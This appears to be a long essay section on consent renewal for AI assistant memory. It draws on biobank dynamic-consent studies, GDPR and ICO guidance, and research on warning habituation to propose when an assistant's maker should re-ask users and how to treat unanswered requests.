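Contacting everyone is slow and expensive. Cote and colleagues spent about $48 for each person they tried to reach, and their interviewers made an average of 8.6 calls for every consent. Dynamic consent, which moves the process online, is partly meant to avoid this. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) points out that it does not require a new question for every study. Someone can give broad consent through the system and return years later to narrow it or answer a question about something new.

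The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, which recruited 13,393 adults in a rural Italian valley, has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that Italian privacy law required specific consent and renewed consent for new studies. The researchers thought that repeatedly contacting everyone would cost too much, so they put the choices online.

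Participants fill in the form at the study center, where an assistant can help. To join, they must agree to some items, such as giving blood. They are free to decide whether the study may share their data with partner institutions, whether it may contact them again, which health findings they want to hear about, and what should happen to their samples if they die or lose the capacity to decide. They can change these choices later on a password-protected page or by telephone.

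Between 2011 and 2018, 22 people, or about one in 600, changed a consent choice. The most common change concerned whether to hear about health findings. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, so many of them look like second thoughts about a recent decision rather than responses to new circumstances. The longest gap between consent and a change was more than five and a half years.

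Mascalzoni and colleagues, who work on the study, stress that participants in a 2014 survey valued being able to change their choices. People can value an option they never use. Participants may also have had little to react to, since the first round of follow-up began only in 2019. But the numbers don't show whether participants had reconsidered and kept their choices or had forgotten that they could change them.

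Australia's CTRL, pronounced "control", had more trouble getting people to register. Australian Genomics, a national research program, offered it to patients and families in a study of inherited heart conditions. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluation of CTRL* that 15.5% of those invited during recruitment registered, as did 11.8% of those invited later by email, for a total of 91 people. CTRL was an optional extra for people who had already consented to the main study, which probably kept the numbers down.

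Of those who registered, about 82% would share their data with universities but only 45% with companies, and 44% restricted research to their own condition. A single yes-or-no question would have hidden these differences. Among users whose visits the team could track, though, 78% logged in only once. One person looked at the news page, and nobody opened the page for contacting the researchers.

Fifty-eight of the 91 had asked to hear whenever the program shared their data for new research. The team emailed 50 of them when this happened, and none logged back in. Haas and colleagues treat this partly as a sign that the messages had not tired anyone out, because nobody returned to switch them off. That reading is generous, since ignoring an email is easier than logging in to stop it, and the team did not report whether people had read the messages. People may also have read the emails and been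 content just to know. Haas and colleagues do ask whether systems that people use so little justify the investment.

### Unchanged settings and changed minds

Even if almost nobody changes a setting, that may not mean users' preferences are stable. When people gave samples to a Mayo Clinic biobank in the United States, they said whether their relatives could have access to the samples after they died. Researchers later asked them again in a survey, which 1,164 people completed, a response rate of 72%. Forty percent of respondents gave an answer inconsistent with their original choice.

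Of those whose answers differed, 94% had originally restricted access and were now comfortable with wider access. Only about 2% of all respondents had become more restrictive. The old form was mostly too strict for these donors, and a rule of never asking again would have continued to block access they no longer minded.

CHRIS also has a question about what happens after death, but only eight people changed their answer to it. The populations and the wording differ, so the gap between 40% and almost zero can't be treated as a measurement. Some of the Mayo donors may never have had a firm view and answered differently on a different day. Even so, much of the gap most likely arose because the Mayo researchers asked everyone, while CHRIS waited for people to come forward.

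Other evidence on stability is mixed. *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking* compared two surveys of the same 45 patients and found that 20 had changed their answers about which type of consent they preferred. However, *Sustained agreement rates in the longitudinal assessment of lupus patients* reports that patients at a German biobank continued to accept broad consent as the forms changed, and only one withdrew. Patients' agreement to take part may well be more stable than their views on the details. Similarly, someone could still be happy with an assistant's memory after two years but want it to forget her former partner.

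### Broad or dynamic consent

Biobanks have mostly chosen broad consent. In *Data in question*, a survey of European biobank professionals, 59.7% said their consent forms allowed use in multiple projects without re-consent, and 9.5% said participants could choose their level of involvement. *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* (Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida, 2025) found that 15 of 21 respondents thought re-consent necessary, but only three of the 12 biobanks with children's samples had ever obtained it.

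Critics of broad consent object that nobody can give informed consent to research that no one has yet imagined. Its defenders reply that people can knowingly choose to let others decide. A volunteer who trusts the biobank and its ethics committee exercises her autonomy by signing, and repeated questions may suggest that her first answer was inadequate. Some participants in the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed wondered why researchers were asking again instead of getting on with the research.

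Asking participants for permission for each use can also undermine solidarity, because many people see a biobank as something they contribute to together, like a public library. Dixon-Woods and colleagues add that some versions of dynamic consent leave participants to enforce their own agreements and face more choices than they want.

Supporters of dynamic consent think their critics have misunderstood it. Mascalzoni and colleagues point out that CHRIS still has oversight bodies and fixed rules, that people make their choices within them, and that it respects participants' preferences about how often to contact them. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues note that broad consent is no protection when the law changes. In 2013 Sweden's data regulator temporarily suspended LifeGene, a biobank that had already recruited many people, because it judged that the consent would not meet forthcoming rules. *Organoid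 biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* argues that meeting the conditions for informed consent does not guarantee that someone is acting autonomously, and that dynamic consent can help by letting donors choose different forms of consent for different studies.

Another common objection is that online systems exclude people who are less comfortable with technology. The evidence for and against this is limited. Older people in CHRIS found the platform harder to use, and the study kept paper materials and a telephone line for them. In CTRL, patients who registered did not differ from the others in age or education, though the numbers were small and the team could not analyze ethnicity.

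Surveys of what people want do not settle the dispute. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39.0% of respondents wanted to be asked about each project and 17.7% wanted to be asked only once. Among the cancer patients, 59.6% preferred one-time consent and 10.1% wanted to be asked every time. The Swiss respondents were imagining a biobank and the patients were closer to a real one, which may explain part of the difference. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more restrictive about hypothetical research than about actual requests.

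In another group of cancer patients, 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, while 51.7% said it would make them feel respected and involved. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some patients must have held both views.

*Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* (Wallace and Miola, 2021) describes four small discussion groups with members of EXCEED, a British health study with more than 10,000 participants. Wallace and Miola expected enthusiasm for dynamic consent from these members, who were already helping to advise the study. The members liked the idea of updating their details and choosing how to withdraw, but they trusted the researchers and saw no strong need for a new system. Several could not remember what they had agreed to and thought a reminder would be useful. One suggested hearing from the study no more than two or three times a year, which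 matched the general feeling.

Wallace and colleagues propose an approach they call "responsive autonomy", in which researchers would discuss their plans with participants throughout a study, perhaps through a website or newsletter, and participants would have a responsibility to respond. The researchers would then know more about what people expected and would not have to guess when a change called for re-consent. This would correct a fault in the usual arrangement, in which committees debate what a reasonable participant would want without talking to any. But CTRL had a news page and a contact form, and its users ignored both. If most participants don't respond, researchers will still have to guess, or will hear mainly from a few enthusiasts.

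In practice the two sides are closer than their names suggest, since both accept that participants may leave decisions to others and both rely on oversight. Defenders of broad consent are right that few people want to manage their permissions. The Mayo survey supports their opponents' point that old permissions can be a poor guide to what people now want. Neither a single signature nor a settings page solves that problem, so someone has to ask participants again, at least occasionally.

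*The evolution of withdrawal* describes three levels of withdrawal at UK Biobank. Participants can stop further contact, stop the biobank from collecting more information about them, or stop all further use of what it holds. A memory review could offer similar levels, so that Ruth could stop her assistant from learning anything new without losing her glossary.

### When someone can no longer decide

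In long studies, some participants inevitably lose the ability to consent. ACT studies dementia, yet its re-consent exercise covered only cognitively intact people. The Cognitive Function and Ageing Study let other people agree on behalf of some participants. That keeps those participants in the research, but it replaces their own judgment with someone else's view of what they would want.

CHRIS participants say in advance what should happen to their data and samples if they die or lose capacity. Researchers could keep using them, according to 86.45% of participants, while 8.67% wanted them anonymized and 4.88% wanted them destroyed. More than one in eight therefore did not choose the option most convenient for researchers, and a relative might not have guessed their choice.

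Advance choices have a weakness too, because a healthy person is deciding for a future self whose interests may differ. The 40% who answered differently in the Mayo survey were also asked about a time when they could no longer speak for themselves. It makes sense to confirm such choices periodically while the person still can.

Dementia researchers commonly also seek repeated assent, which is agreement from someone who cannot give full consent. A relative or other representative signs the consent form, and at each visit the researcher asks the participant in simple words whether she is happy to continue. If she turns away or becomes upset, the researcher stops. Under the Belmont Report, researchers should honor such objections unless the study offers a treatment she could not get elsewhere.

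An assistant could use both methods. A user might state in advance that her daughter should review the memory if she becomes unable to, and the assistant could ask about one item at a time in plain language. The main difficulty is knowing when to switch to these methods, because a researcher can meet and assess a participant, but an AI company usually has only the user's messages. A program that tried to diagnose dementia from those messages would raise serious privacy problems. Deleting everything as a precaution could also be cruel, since someone with a failing memory may depend on the assistant's memory more than other users do.

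### How far the comparison goes

Like a biobank volunteer, Ruth probably remembers little of what she accepted. People can also forget being asked to re-consent. Generation Scotland had asked its members for permission to send data and samples abroad, but 11 of the 24 people whom Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed did not remember the request. The other 13 all said they had agreed, although the researchers had deliberately invited equal numbers of people who had agreed and people who had refused. Those who refused may have stayed away from the interviews, or forgotten.

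Volunteers, however, mostly join medical research to help other people, and they give researchers a good deal of latitude. Ruth uses an assistant to get her own work done, and a company earns money from it. CTRL's users were much less willing to share with companies than with universities, so ACT's 86% is a poor forecast of how many people would approve a new use of their assistant's memory. But Ruth might lose a useful feature by refusing, while a volunteer usually loses nothing, so she could say yes more often than the volunteers did even if she was less willing.

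The case for asking less often is also weaker for assistants. When people leave a biobank, they weaken research that could help everyone. If Ruth deletes the notes about her back, no other patient is worse off. Broad consent also depends on an independent committee examining each new use. Dixon-Woods and colleagues distinguish it from blanket consent, which is permission without limits. An AI company generally doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to add a new use for memory, so a single agreement to "memory" is closer to blanket consent than to the broad consent that biobanks defend.

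Assistants have the clearest advantage in contacting people. The Detroit team could not find more than a third of the people it was looking for, whereas Ruth opens her assistant most evenings, and asking her a question would cost the company almost nothing. But the expense of asking also kept researchers from asking too often. EXCEED's volunteers, who liked and trusted their study, still thought two or three messages a year would be enough.

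## Events and dates that should prompt an assistant to ask again

If people will put up with only two or three messages a year, a company has to choose carefully when to send them. A trigger is whatever causes a check-in or a request for re-consent. It can be a date, such as the anniversary of signing up; an event, such as a new feature; or a threshold, such as the hundredth saved memory.

### Dates, events and thresholds

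Dates are the easiest trigger to set. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends that organizations in doubt consider refreshing consent every two years, though it accepts that some should ask more often and others can justify waiting longer. Scheduled reviews also help when a user's circumstances change and nobody tells the assistant. If Ruth leaves her partner and doesn't mention it, she can still delete the notes about him at the next review.

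Requests sent on fixed dates can miss product changes, because companies change their products on their own schedule. On a two-year cycle, someone who accepted ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 would have received her next request in February 2026. By then ChatGPT had been drawing on past chats for ten months, and the move to memory synthesis was four months away. With a yearly cycle, she would have waited just as long after the first change, because the February 2025 request would have come two months before it. Scheduled requests also interrupt people for whom nothing has changed.

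A consent request tied to an event reaches users when they have something to decide, and a company always knows when it adds a feature. However, the company also decides what counts as a change, and it has a commercial reason to describe a new use of data as an improvement. It learns about events in a user's life only if the user mentions them. Some changes are also too gradual to count as events. Ruth's profile grew from two lines into a description of her health, her family and her clients, but it didn't become a different kind of record on any single day.

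Thresholds are meant for that kind of growth. For example, an assistant could offer a review when it holds 50 items, though no good evidence supports any particular number. The number of items is also a poor measure of risk. Counting only sensitive items would be better, but the software would have to recognize them, and the AI labels in the study of donated ChatGPT memories were not very reliable.

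These triggers have different weaknesses, so a company probably needs more than one kind. Events work well for changes the company makes, and an occasional scheduled check-in can catch most of what they miss. Thresholds are harder to justify, except when the assistant first saves a sensitive item, because data law already treats sensitive data differently.

### When data law requires a new request

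Consent is one of six legal grounds on which a company can use personal data under the GDPR. A company that relies on it must ask for consent to a specific purpose. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, warns against "function creep", in which a company gradually widens what it does with data after people have agreed to hand it over. A purpose as vague as "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough.

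One of the board's examples resembles an assistant's situation. A cable TV network has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch. Later it wants to let other companies use the same viewing habits to target advertising. That is a new purpose, so the network needs new consent.

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. According to the European Data Protection Board, how long consent lasts depends on the context, what the person originally agreed to and what they expect. If the company's use of the data changes considerably, the old consent is no longer valid. The board also recommends refreshing consent "at appropriate intervals" as good practice, but doesn't define those intervals.

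The UK's rules come from the same law, and the ICO's *What is valid consent* says more bluntly that there is "no such thing as 'evolving' consent". A company cannot infer a broader agreement from someone's failure to object. Consent can also run out, as in the ICO's example of a gym whose members sign up for emails on getting in shape for that year's summer holiday. Their consent ends with the summer, even if nobody cancels it. Ruth accepted memory to avoid repeating herself, which suggests a limited purpose but sets no such end point.

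British law has also become more explicit about reuse. A 2025 act of Parliament added an article on it to the UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under it, a company that collected data on the basis of consent can generally reuse the data for a new purpose only with new consent. The exceptions are narrow, and several apply only if the company cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent. An assistant's maker could hardly claim that, since it can ask users whenever they log in.

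People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board gives two relevant examples. In one, a lifestyle app asks to use the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and then works only to a limited extent when a user withdraws permission. The board concludes that the consent was never valid. In the other, a shopper stops sharing her preferences with a fashion retailer and goes back to receiving general discounts. This is acceptable because she has lost only the incentive for sharing them. Ruth would be in the shopper's position if she turned off email search and got less personal answers about her travel plans. If the company also took away her glossary, she would be closer to the app user's position.

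### When a company has no duty to ask

None of this obliges a company to ask again if it never relied on consent. It could argue that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user, or that the user's interests do not override its "legitimate interest" in using the data. The ICO suggests legitimate interests as the better choice for some services that make the use of data a condition of service.

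The GDPR would still require the company to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it, and to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* quotes the test from a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Compatibility depends on whether there is a "sufficiently close link" between the two purposes and whether the new use respects people's legitimate expectations. People can object to uses based on legitimate interests, and the company must stop direct marketing if they object to it. The law therefore requires a notification and a right to object instead of a request for re-consent.

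If a company asked for consent and the user withdraws it, the company may not quietly continue on some other ground. This gives companies an awkward incentive not to ask, because a company that never asks has more freedom later.

Sensitive data is harder to keep without asking. The GDPR bans the use of information about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, and neither a contract nor a legitimate interest counts as one. For an ordinary commercial assistant, the obvious exception is explicit consent, which a person has to express in words. The ICO gives the example of two beauty spas. At one, customers write down their skin conditions on a form that explains how the spa will use them, which is arguably only implied consent. At the other, customers also tick a box next to the words "I consent", which makes it explicit. Ruth's message about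 her knee is more like the first form, because she chose to type it but never said that the assistant could keep it.

*Memory as cookies* argues that the EU's cookie rules should apply to AI memory because it serves the same purposes as website cookies, such as recognizing users and personalizing what they see. Those rules require consent for most storage, so a company could no longer rely on legitimate interests instead. But they concern information on the user's own device, and the article is about local memory, so its argument is weaker for notes that a company keeps on its servers.

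The duty to keep personal information accurate applies whatever a company's legal ground for using it. Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR requires companies to keep personal information accurate and up to date, and that California's privacy law gives people a right to correct it. California also counts inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so the guess that Ruth is anxious about alcohol could be as regulated as anything she typed. A company with no duty to renew her consent might still want to ask her to review the assistant's memory every year, because she is best placed to spot the mistake.

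Regulators have begun to discuss memory in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) in February. It lists measures for organizations, including separate compartments for memory, strict retention periods and ways to manage consent. It does not address people's use of agents at home, so it offers limited help with an assistant like Ruth's. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026), concludes that adding such an agent to an existing service will often be a genuine change in how the service uses data, and that the company should then reassess whether it complies. The ICO published early thoughts on agents in January 2026, but Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*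 notes that the report is explicitly not guidance.

### What companies changed and what they told people

The clearest real example of a new purpose is Meta's announcement in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they saw (Meta, 2025). Someone who chatted about hiking might start seeing ads for boots. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. Roytburg (2025) reported that the change covered the assistant on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and in the company's new smart glasses.

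Meta gave people ten weeks' warning, sending notices and emails from October 7 for a change on December 16, but the wording was much less helpful. The first notice invited people to learn how Meta would use their "info in new ways to personalize your experience", and they had to click through to find out that this meant their AI chats (Belanger, 2025, *Meta won’t allow users to opt out of targeted ads based on AI chats*).

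According to iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads*, users could opt out only by no longer using Meta AI. The message was therefore a notification, although the change was very similar to the one in the cable TV example. iGeeksBlog reports that Meta left out users in the EU, the UK and South Korea because of their privacy laws. Meta gave no reason in its own announcement. It said the change covered "most regions" and that it hoped to extend it everywhere.

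Meta promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show people ads. The promise did not mention recommended posts and videos, which the same change affected. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Asking the user for consent cannot fully solve that problem. If Ruth agrees to let a company use her chats for advertising, she also decides for her brother, whose drinking she discussed in them.

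Ads in ChatGPT raise the same issue if memories help to choose them. An ad that matches only the question on the screen does not use stored memories. If Ruth asked about a weekend in the hills and got an ad for knee supports because of a chat in September, OpenAI would be using her memories for a new purpose and should ask her first. OpenAI's help page on memory does not mention advertising, so she could not find out there whether this might happen.

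The changes to ChatGPT's memory are harder to classify because the purpose stayed roughly the same. In April 2025 ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats. People had written many of these without expecting ChatGPT to use them again, so the chats were a new source and asking again was appropriate. The June 2026 redesign mostly changed how the system processed what it already had, so a notification would be enough, provided it took users straight to the new summary. One could reasonably argue for asking, though, because a profile that rewrites itself may well be a considerable change by the European board's standard.

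In its publicly announced redesign of ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI treats some workplaces more cautiously than individual users. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated company accounts, the new memory is off by default, and members can choose to use it only after an administrator makes it available. The reason is probably legal, since OpenAI's health privacy agreements with these customers do not cover the feature. Still, this shows that OpenAI can offer the new memory as a choice.

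Connecting an email account requires the user to act, so the assistant can ask for consent on the connection screen. But it can be unclear how much one click covers. In an example from the ICO, someone who drops a business card into a prize draw box in a coffee shop has agreed to enter the draw but not to receive marketing. Similarly, Ruth connected her email to find a flight, which does not obviously allow the assistant to use years of correspondence to personalize unrelated answers. The assistant could settle this by asking her separately whether it may search her email when she asks and whether it may use her email for memory. Google went further by making people reconnect Gmail for Personal Intelligence.

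Someone who imports her profile from a rival assistant has agreed to the transfer, but she may not know what the profile contains. A profile from ChatGPT could include health details that Claude would not save by default, and inferences she has never read. Before using any of the imported text, the new assistant should show it to her and let her remove parts of it. It should also tell her that the old company still has the original.

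### Changes in the user's life

Turning 18 is the easiest personal event to plan for. OpenAI lets parents manage some memory controls on linked teen accounts, and the user should presumably take these over at 18. Under the GDPR, children can consent for themselves earlier, at 16, or as young as 13 in countries that choose a lower age. A parent's consent stays valid after the child reaches that age if the child does nothing, but the company must tell the child that they can withdraw it.

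Biobanks that hold children's samples have the same problem. In *When Children Become Adults*, Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016) object to calling it "re-consent" when a biobank asks these participants for consent as adults, because they never consented as children. They compare four policies, ranging from leaving young adults to find out for themselves to destroying the samples of anyone who does not agree. They recommend contacting everyone at maturity, explaining what the biobank holds and offering a real chance to withdraw. Ideally the timing would depend on each person's maturity, but they consider this unworkable for a biobank that has lost touch with its participants and suggest a fixed age. An assistant is in touch with its users, but judging their maturity from their chats would be intrusive, so a birthday is still the better trigger. The message should also show the new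 adult what the assistant has stored, since, unlike a tissue sample, it may include embarrassing things she wrote at 14.

When a user first discloses health information, the assistant should ask whether it may remember health information in general. Asking about every symptom would make ordinary conversations tiresome. Claude's one-time notice about sensitive topics is a good model because Claude adds nothing to memory until the user decides.

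Bereavement is different because a request about memory would be unwelcome just when the event occurs. Giesbertz and colleagues warn that a letter about a sample from a childhood cancer could distress the recipient, but add that survivors may be very eager to contribute to research. A widow might likewise find a list of facts about her husband unbearable, or she might be glad that the assistant has kept them. The assistant cannot know which, so if she mentions his death, it should postpone any scheduled review and delete nothing unless she asks.

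After a long absence, people may have forgotten that the memory exists, the way many of the lung cancer patients in Detroit had forgotten their study. The ICO suggests that organizations without regular contact send occasional reminders of the right to withdraw. Its guidance on cookies describes a website that stores a visitor's choice for six months and asks again if she returns after that. An assistant could likewise ask a returning user whether to use the old memories before it draws on them. This seems better than emailing people who have stopped using the product, since the email would be hard to tell from an advertisement.

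### Two years of prompts for Ruth

One rule covers most of these cases. The company asks the user again when it wants to use memory for a new purpose or add to it from a new source, notifies the user when it redesigns the feature, and offers a review once a year. The table applies this rule to Ruth. The assistant in the table is fictional, but the dates of two of its changes come from ChatGPT.

| Date | What happens | What the rule requires |
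|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ruth turns on memory | Her first consent |
| January 2025 | She describes her back injury | Nothing |
| April 2025 | Memory begins drawing on all her past chats | A request |
| October 2025 | One year has passed | A review |
| January 2026 | The company wants to use memories to choose ads | A request |
| February 2026 | The assistant mentions her back in an email to a client | Nothing |
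| March 2026 | She connects her email | A request |
| May 2026 | She separates from her partner | Nothing |
| June 2026 | A background process starts writing her profile | A notification |
| October 2026 | Two years have passed | A review |

After her first consent, Ruth receives six messages in two years: three requests, one notification and two reviews. That averages three a year, the most that the British volunteers in EXCEED thought reasonable. Asking before saving each memory would be far more intrusive, since an active user can have dozens of memories.

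However, four of the six messages arrive between January and October 2026. The second review also falls due in the month of Ruth's knee operation, so she should be able to postpone it. The company could send fewer messages by showing Ruth her stored memories with each request and making the next review due a year later. The requests in April 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 would then replace both reviews, leaving four messages. But the next review would not come until March 2027, so the notes about her former partner could go unexamined for ten months after the separation instead of five. Each request would also take longer to read.

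The rule misses two events that matter to Ruth. It doesn't prompt a request when she first mentions her back, although the law's treatment of health data suggests that the company should ask. Adding a request for the first sensitive item would bring the total to seven. The rule also doesn't prompt a request when the assistant mentions her back in the client email. The company would regard that as ordinary personalization, with no new source or purpose, but to Ruth it is a disclosure to someone who was never supposed to know. A yearly review could show her that the note exists, but only after the client had read the email. Only a better decision about when to use the memory would have prevented the disclosure.

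A refusal should not prompt more requests. In guidance on cookies, the ICO's *How do we manage consent in practice?* calls it unfair to keep asking because the organization wants a different answer, and recommends waiting about six months. By that standard, if Ruth says no to the ads in January, the company should not ask again until about July unless its plans change.

Three of the six messages result from the company's decisions to use past chats, introduce ads and redesign the memory. Ruth caused only one, by connecting her email. A company that worries about interrupting its users could therefore start by making fewer changes to how it handles their memories.

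## Unread reminders and what silence should mean

Even a well-timed message is useless if Ruth clears it without reading it. She probably dismisses dozens of pop-ups a week, and a request about her assistant's memory will look much like the rest. The company has to write a message that people will notice, and decide what the assistant does when they don't answer.

### Why people stop reading

Habituation is the decline in attention to a repeated message. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. If a later warning looks similar, they unconsciously rely on that model and pay less attention to the screen.

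The researchers tested this on 102 students, who spent 15 weekdays using an Android app store built for the study. The students installed and ranked three apps a day, and before each installation the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they could lose course credit for reviewing too many of the forbidden apps.

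At the start, the students turned down 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those who saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, some of them animated, turned down 76%. The students later rated their concern about the four permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so indifference doesn't explain the decline.

These students saw nearly five warnings a day, though, while Ruth would get about three messages a year. Their attention also partly recovered after at least a day without a warning, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the decline. Ruth is therefore unlikely to tire of the check-in itself.

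Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that habituation to routine notifications may spread to security warnings. If it also spreads to check-ins, Ruth could ignore even her first one because she has dismissed so many update notices and cookie banners. Making check-ins look unusual would help only until other companies copied the design.

Consent fatigue is a related problem, in which people get so many permission requests that they answer just to dismiss them. Cookie banners, which ask website visitors whether they accept tracking, have produced a lot of data on it. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 20 million interactions with banners from illow.io, a company that supplies them to websites. When visitors could refuse all tracking with one click, over 60% did so. When refusing took more than one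 click, about 90% accepted. The comparison is partly between countries, so the banners' design may not account for the whole difference. Jha and colleagues conclude that most people wanted the banner gone.

A randomized experiment points the same way. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) gave participants a browser extension that varied the consent banners they saw. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly pushed people toward whatever was easier to reach. Fradkin (2024) had registered the method in advance in *Cookie Consent Dark Patterns and Website Competition*.

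When the banners were not manipulative, these participants accepted all cookies more than half the time. Most illow.io visitors refused them when refusing was easy. The two groups used different websites, and illow.io recorded only people who clicked on something, so neither figure reliably measures what people want. If an assistant's maker announced that 90% of users had approved their memory summary, that figure would mean little unless readers could also see the buttons those users were shown.

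People may be as tired of being steered toward accepting as they are of frequent requests. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 internet users in which 76% found cookie banners annoying. It also cites a study of the 500 top German websites, where 86% of the banners with a "reject" option used visual design to steer people toward accepting. A memory review with two equally prominent buttons might be better received, but only if Ruth looked at it long enough to notice the difference.

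### Messages that people acted on

Some privacy messages do get a response. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) studied 23 Android users for 22 days. In the first week, software on their phones only recorded what their apps did. In the second, participants could use a permission manager to block individual apps from data such as their location or contacts. For the last eight days, they were also due to receive one message a day. Each message stated how many times apps had accessed one kind of data and named three of those apps. A highlighted button opened the permission manager, and other buttons opened a fuller report or let the sharing continue.

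During those eight days, 22 of the 23 participants reviewed their permissions. Sixteen restricted at least one, and 14 of them did so directly after a message. (The paper's abstract gives the share who restricted something as 58%, which is slightly lower than either count.)

The study had no control group, and the permission manager had already been useful without the messages. Fifteen people blocked 272 permissions in the second week, compared with 122 in the final phase. But the share of participants opening the manager fell from 39% on day 10 to 4% on day 14, just before the messages began. Five people who had restricted nothing in the second week restricted permissions once the messages arrived, so the messages probably made a difference.

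The number in the message seems to have mattered most. All eight participants the researchers interviewed said it had caught their attention, and people were more likely to open their settings when the count was higher. One man deleted a weather app because he could not see why it needed his location thousands of times in a few days when he lived in one city. The message gave him a fact he hadn't expected, and he could act on it immediately.

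A reminder could tell Ruth that her assistant holds 14 notes about her health and used them in nine replies last month, including an email to a client. She would learn much more from that than from "Review your memory settings." The reminder could also list the notes, with a delete button beside each one. To produce it, the company would need software that reliably tracks when the assistant uses a memory, and the features that now show sources are not guaranteed to give a complete record.

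Counts can also mislead. Thousands of location readings sound alarming whether or not any did harm, and "312 memories" would sound bad even if most were entries in Ruth's glossary. The phone messages weren't neutral either. Almuhimedi and colleagues highlighted the button they wanted people to press, and worded the option to keep sharing to stress what people would lose. Steering people this way is easier to justify in a test of privacy nudges than in a check-in meant to find out what the user wants.

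The effect also weakened quickly. The first message about a given kind of data led people to open their settings 23 times out of 41. A second message about the same data, four days later, did so only 11 times. Almuhimedi and colleagues suggest that people's preferences had not changed in so short a time, which fits the rise in deliberate decisions to keep sharing, from 5 to 12. Ignored messages also rose, from 13 to 18, which looks more like habituation. The researchers left open whether the messages would keep working over a longer period.

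Apple later used a similar message on a much larger scale. According to How-To Geek's *Why Your iPhone Keeps Asking You About Background Location Use*, iPhones running iOS 13, released in September 2019, regularly show owners how many times an app has used their location in the background and over how many days. Owners also see a map of the places and can reduce the app's access. iClarified's *iOS 13 Privacy Controls Decreased Background Location Tracking by 68%* (2020) reports an analysis by the company Location Sciences, which found that background location data fell by 68% afterward.

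This is encouraging, but it doesn't replicate the phone study. MarTech's *There's been a nearly 70% decline in always-on location data* notes that the data came from a single British app publisher. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019) explains that, in the same release, Apple also stopped apps from offering "always allow" when they first asked for someone's location. Some of the decline must have come from people who never gave permanent access and so had no such permission for a reminder to change.

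In *Advice on Keep Location Always permissions*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer says that the company's location reminders respond to changes in location use rather than follow a fixed schedule, and tend to come sooner when someone is traveling. A memory review could likewise come early if the assistant suddenly began using health notes in work emails.

Companies may keep people's attention best by leaving out most of what they could ask. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) proposes not showing people permission requests that are expected, reversible or of no concern to them. By that standard, Ruth's review should skip her British spelling and most of her glossary. It should include the guess about alcohol, which she doesn't expect, and the use of health notes in emails, which she can't undo once a client has read the email.

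### How to read a missing answer

Even good messages go unanswered. Participants in the phone study ignored a third of theirs, although they had volunteered and were getting a gift card for taking part.

It is often impossible to tell what a missing answer means. An assistant's maker can easily reach anyone who still uses the product, so the closest comparison in the Detroit lung cancer studies is with the 252 people who promised to return a form and never did, more than twice as many as refused. The refusal rate among people who were reached and well enough to answer was about 31% if all 252 were politely declining, and about 9% if all were willing but disorganized. The interviewers' notes suggest a mixture. Cote and colleagues report that some people had forgotten the form or thrown it away by accident, while others were uncomfortable about submitting their data.

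The Detroit team also had 627 former participants who had died. Its review board allowed it to submit their data without names, even if they had not been asked before they died, and they made up 45% of the people whose data the team could finally use. The team could not include people who had agreed by phone but lost the form.

### Carry on, stop or narrow

A silence rule determines what the system does when the user does not answer. The system can carry on as before, stop, or limit its use of memory, for example by keeping old data but collecting nothing new.

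The choice of how to treat silence can matter more than the answers people give. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (Hess, Indelicato and colleagues, 2018) describes a US research registry of children who have had proton therapy, a type of radiation treatment mostly used for cancer. Parents enroll young children, so the registry has to ask participants for their own consent when they turn 18. The rule at its lead hospital, Massachusetts General, was to try to contact them three times and then remove anyone who had not replied. By December 2016, 28 participants there had reached adulthood. Six agreed to stay, two declined and 20 did not respond.

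The registry would keep six of these 28 people if silence meant stopping, and 26 if it meant carrying on. The hospital's review board switched to the second rule, so participants who reach adulthood now stay in the registry unless they opt out. The registry must still try at least three times to reach them (Anderson, Iampieri and colleagues, 2022, *Re-Consenting Pediatric Research Participants as Legal Adulthood Approaches*).

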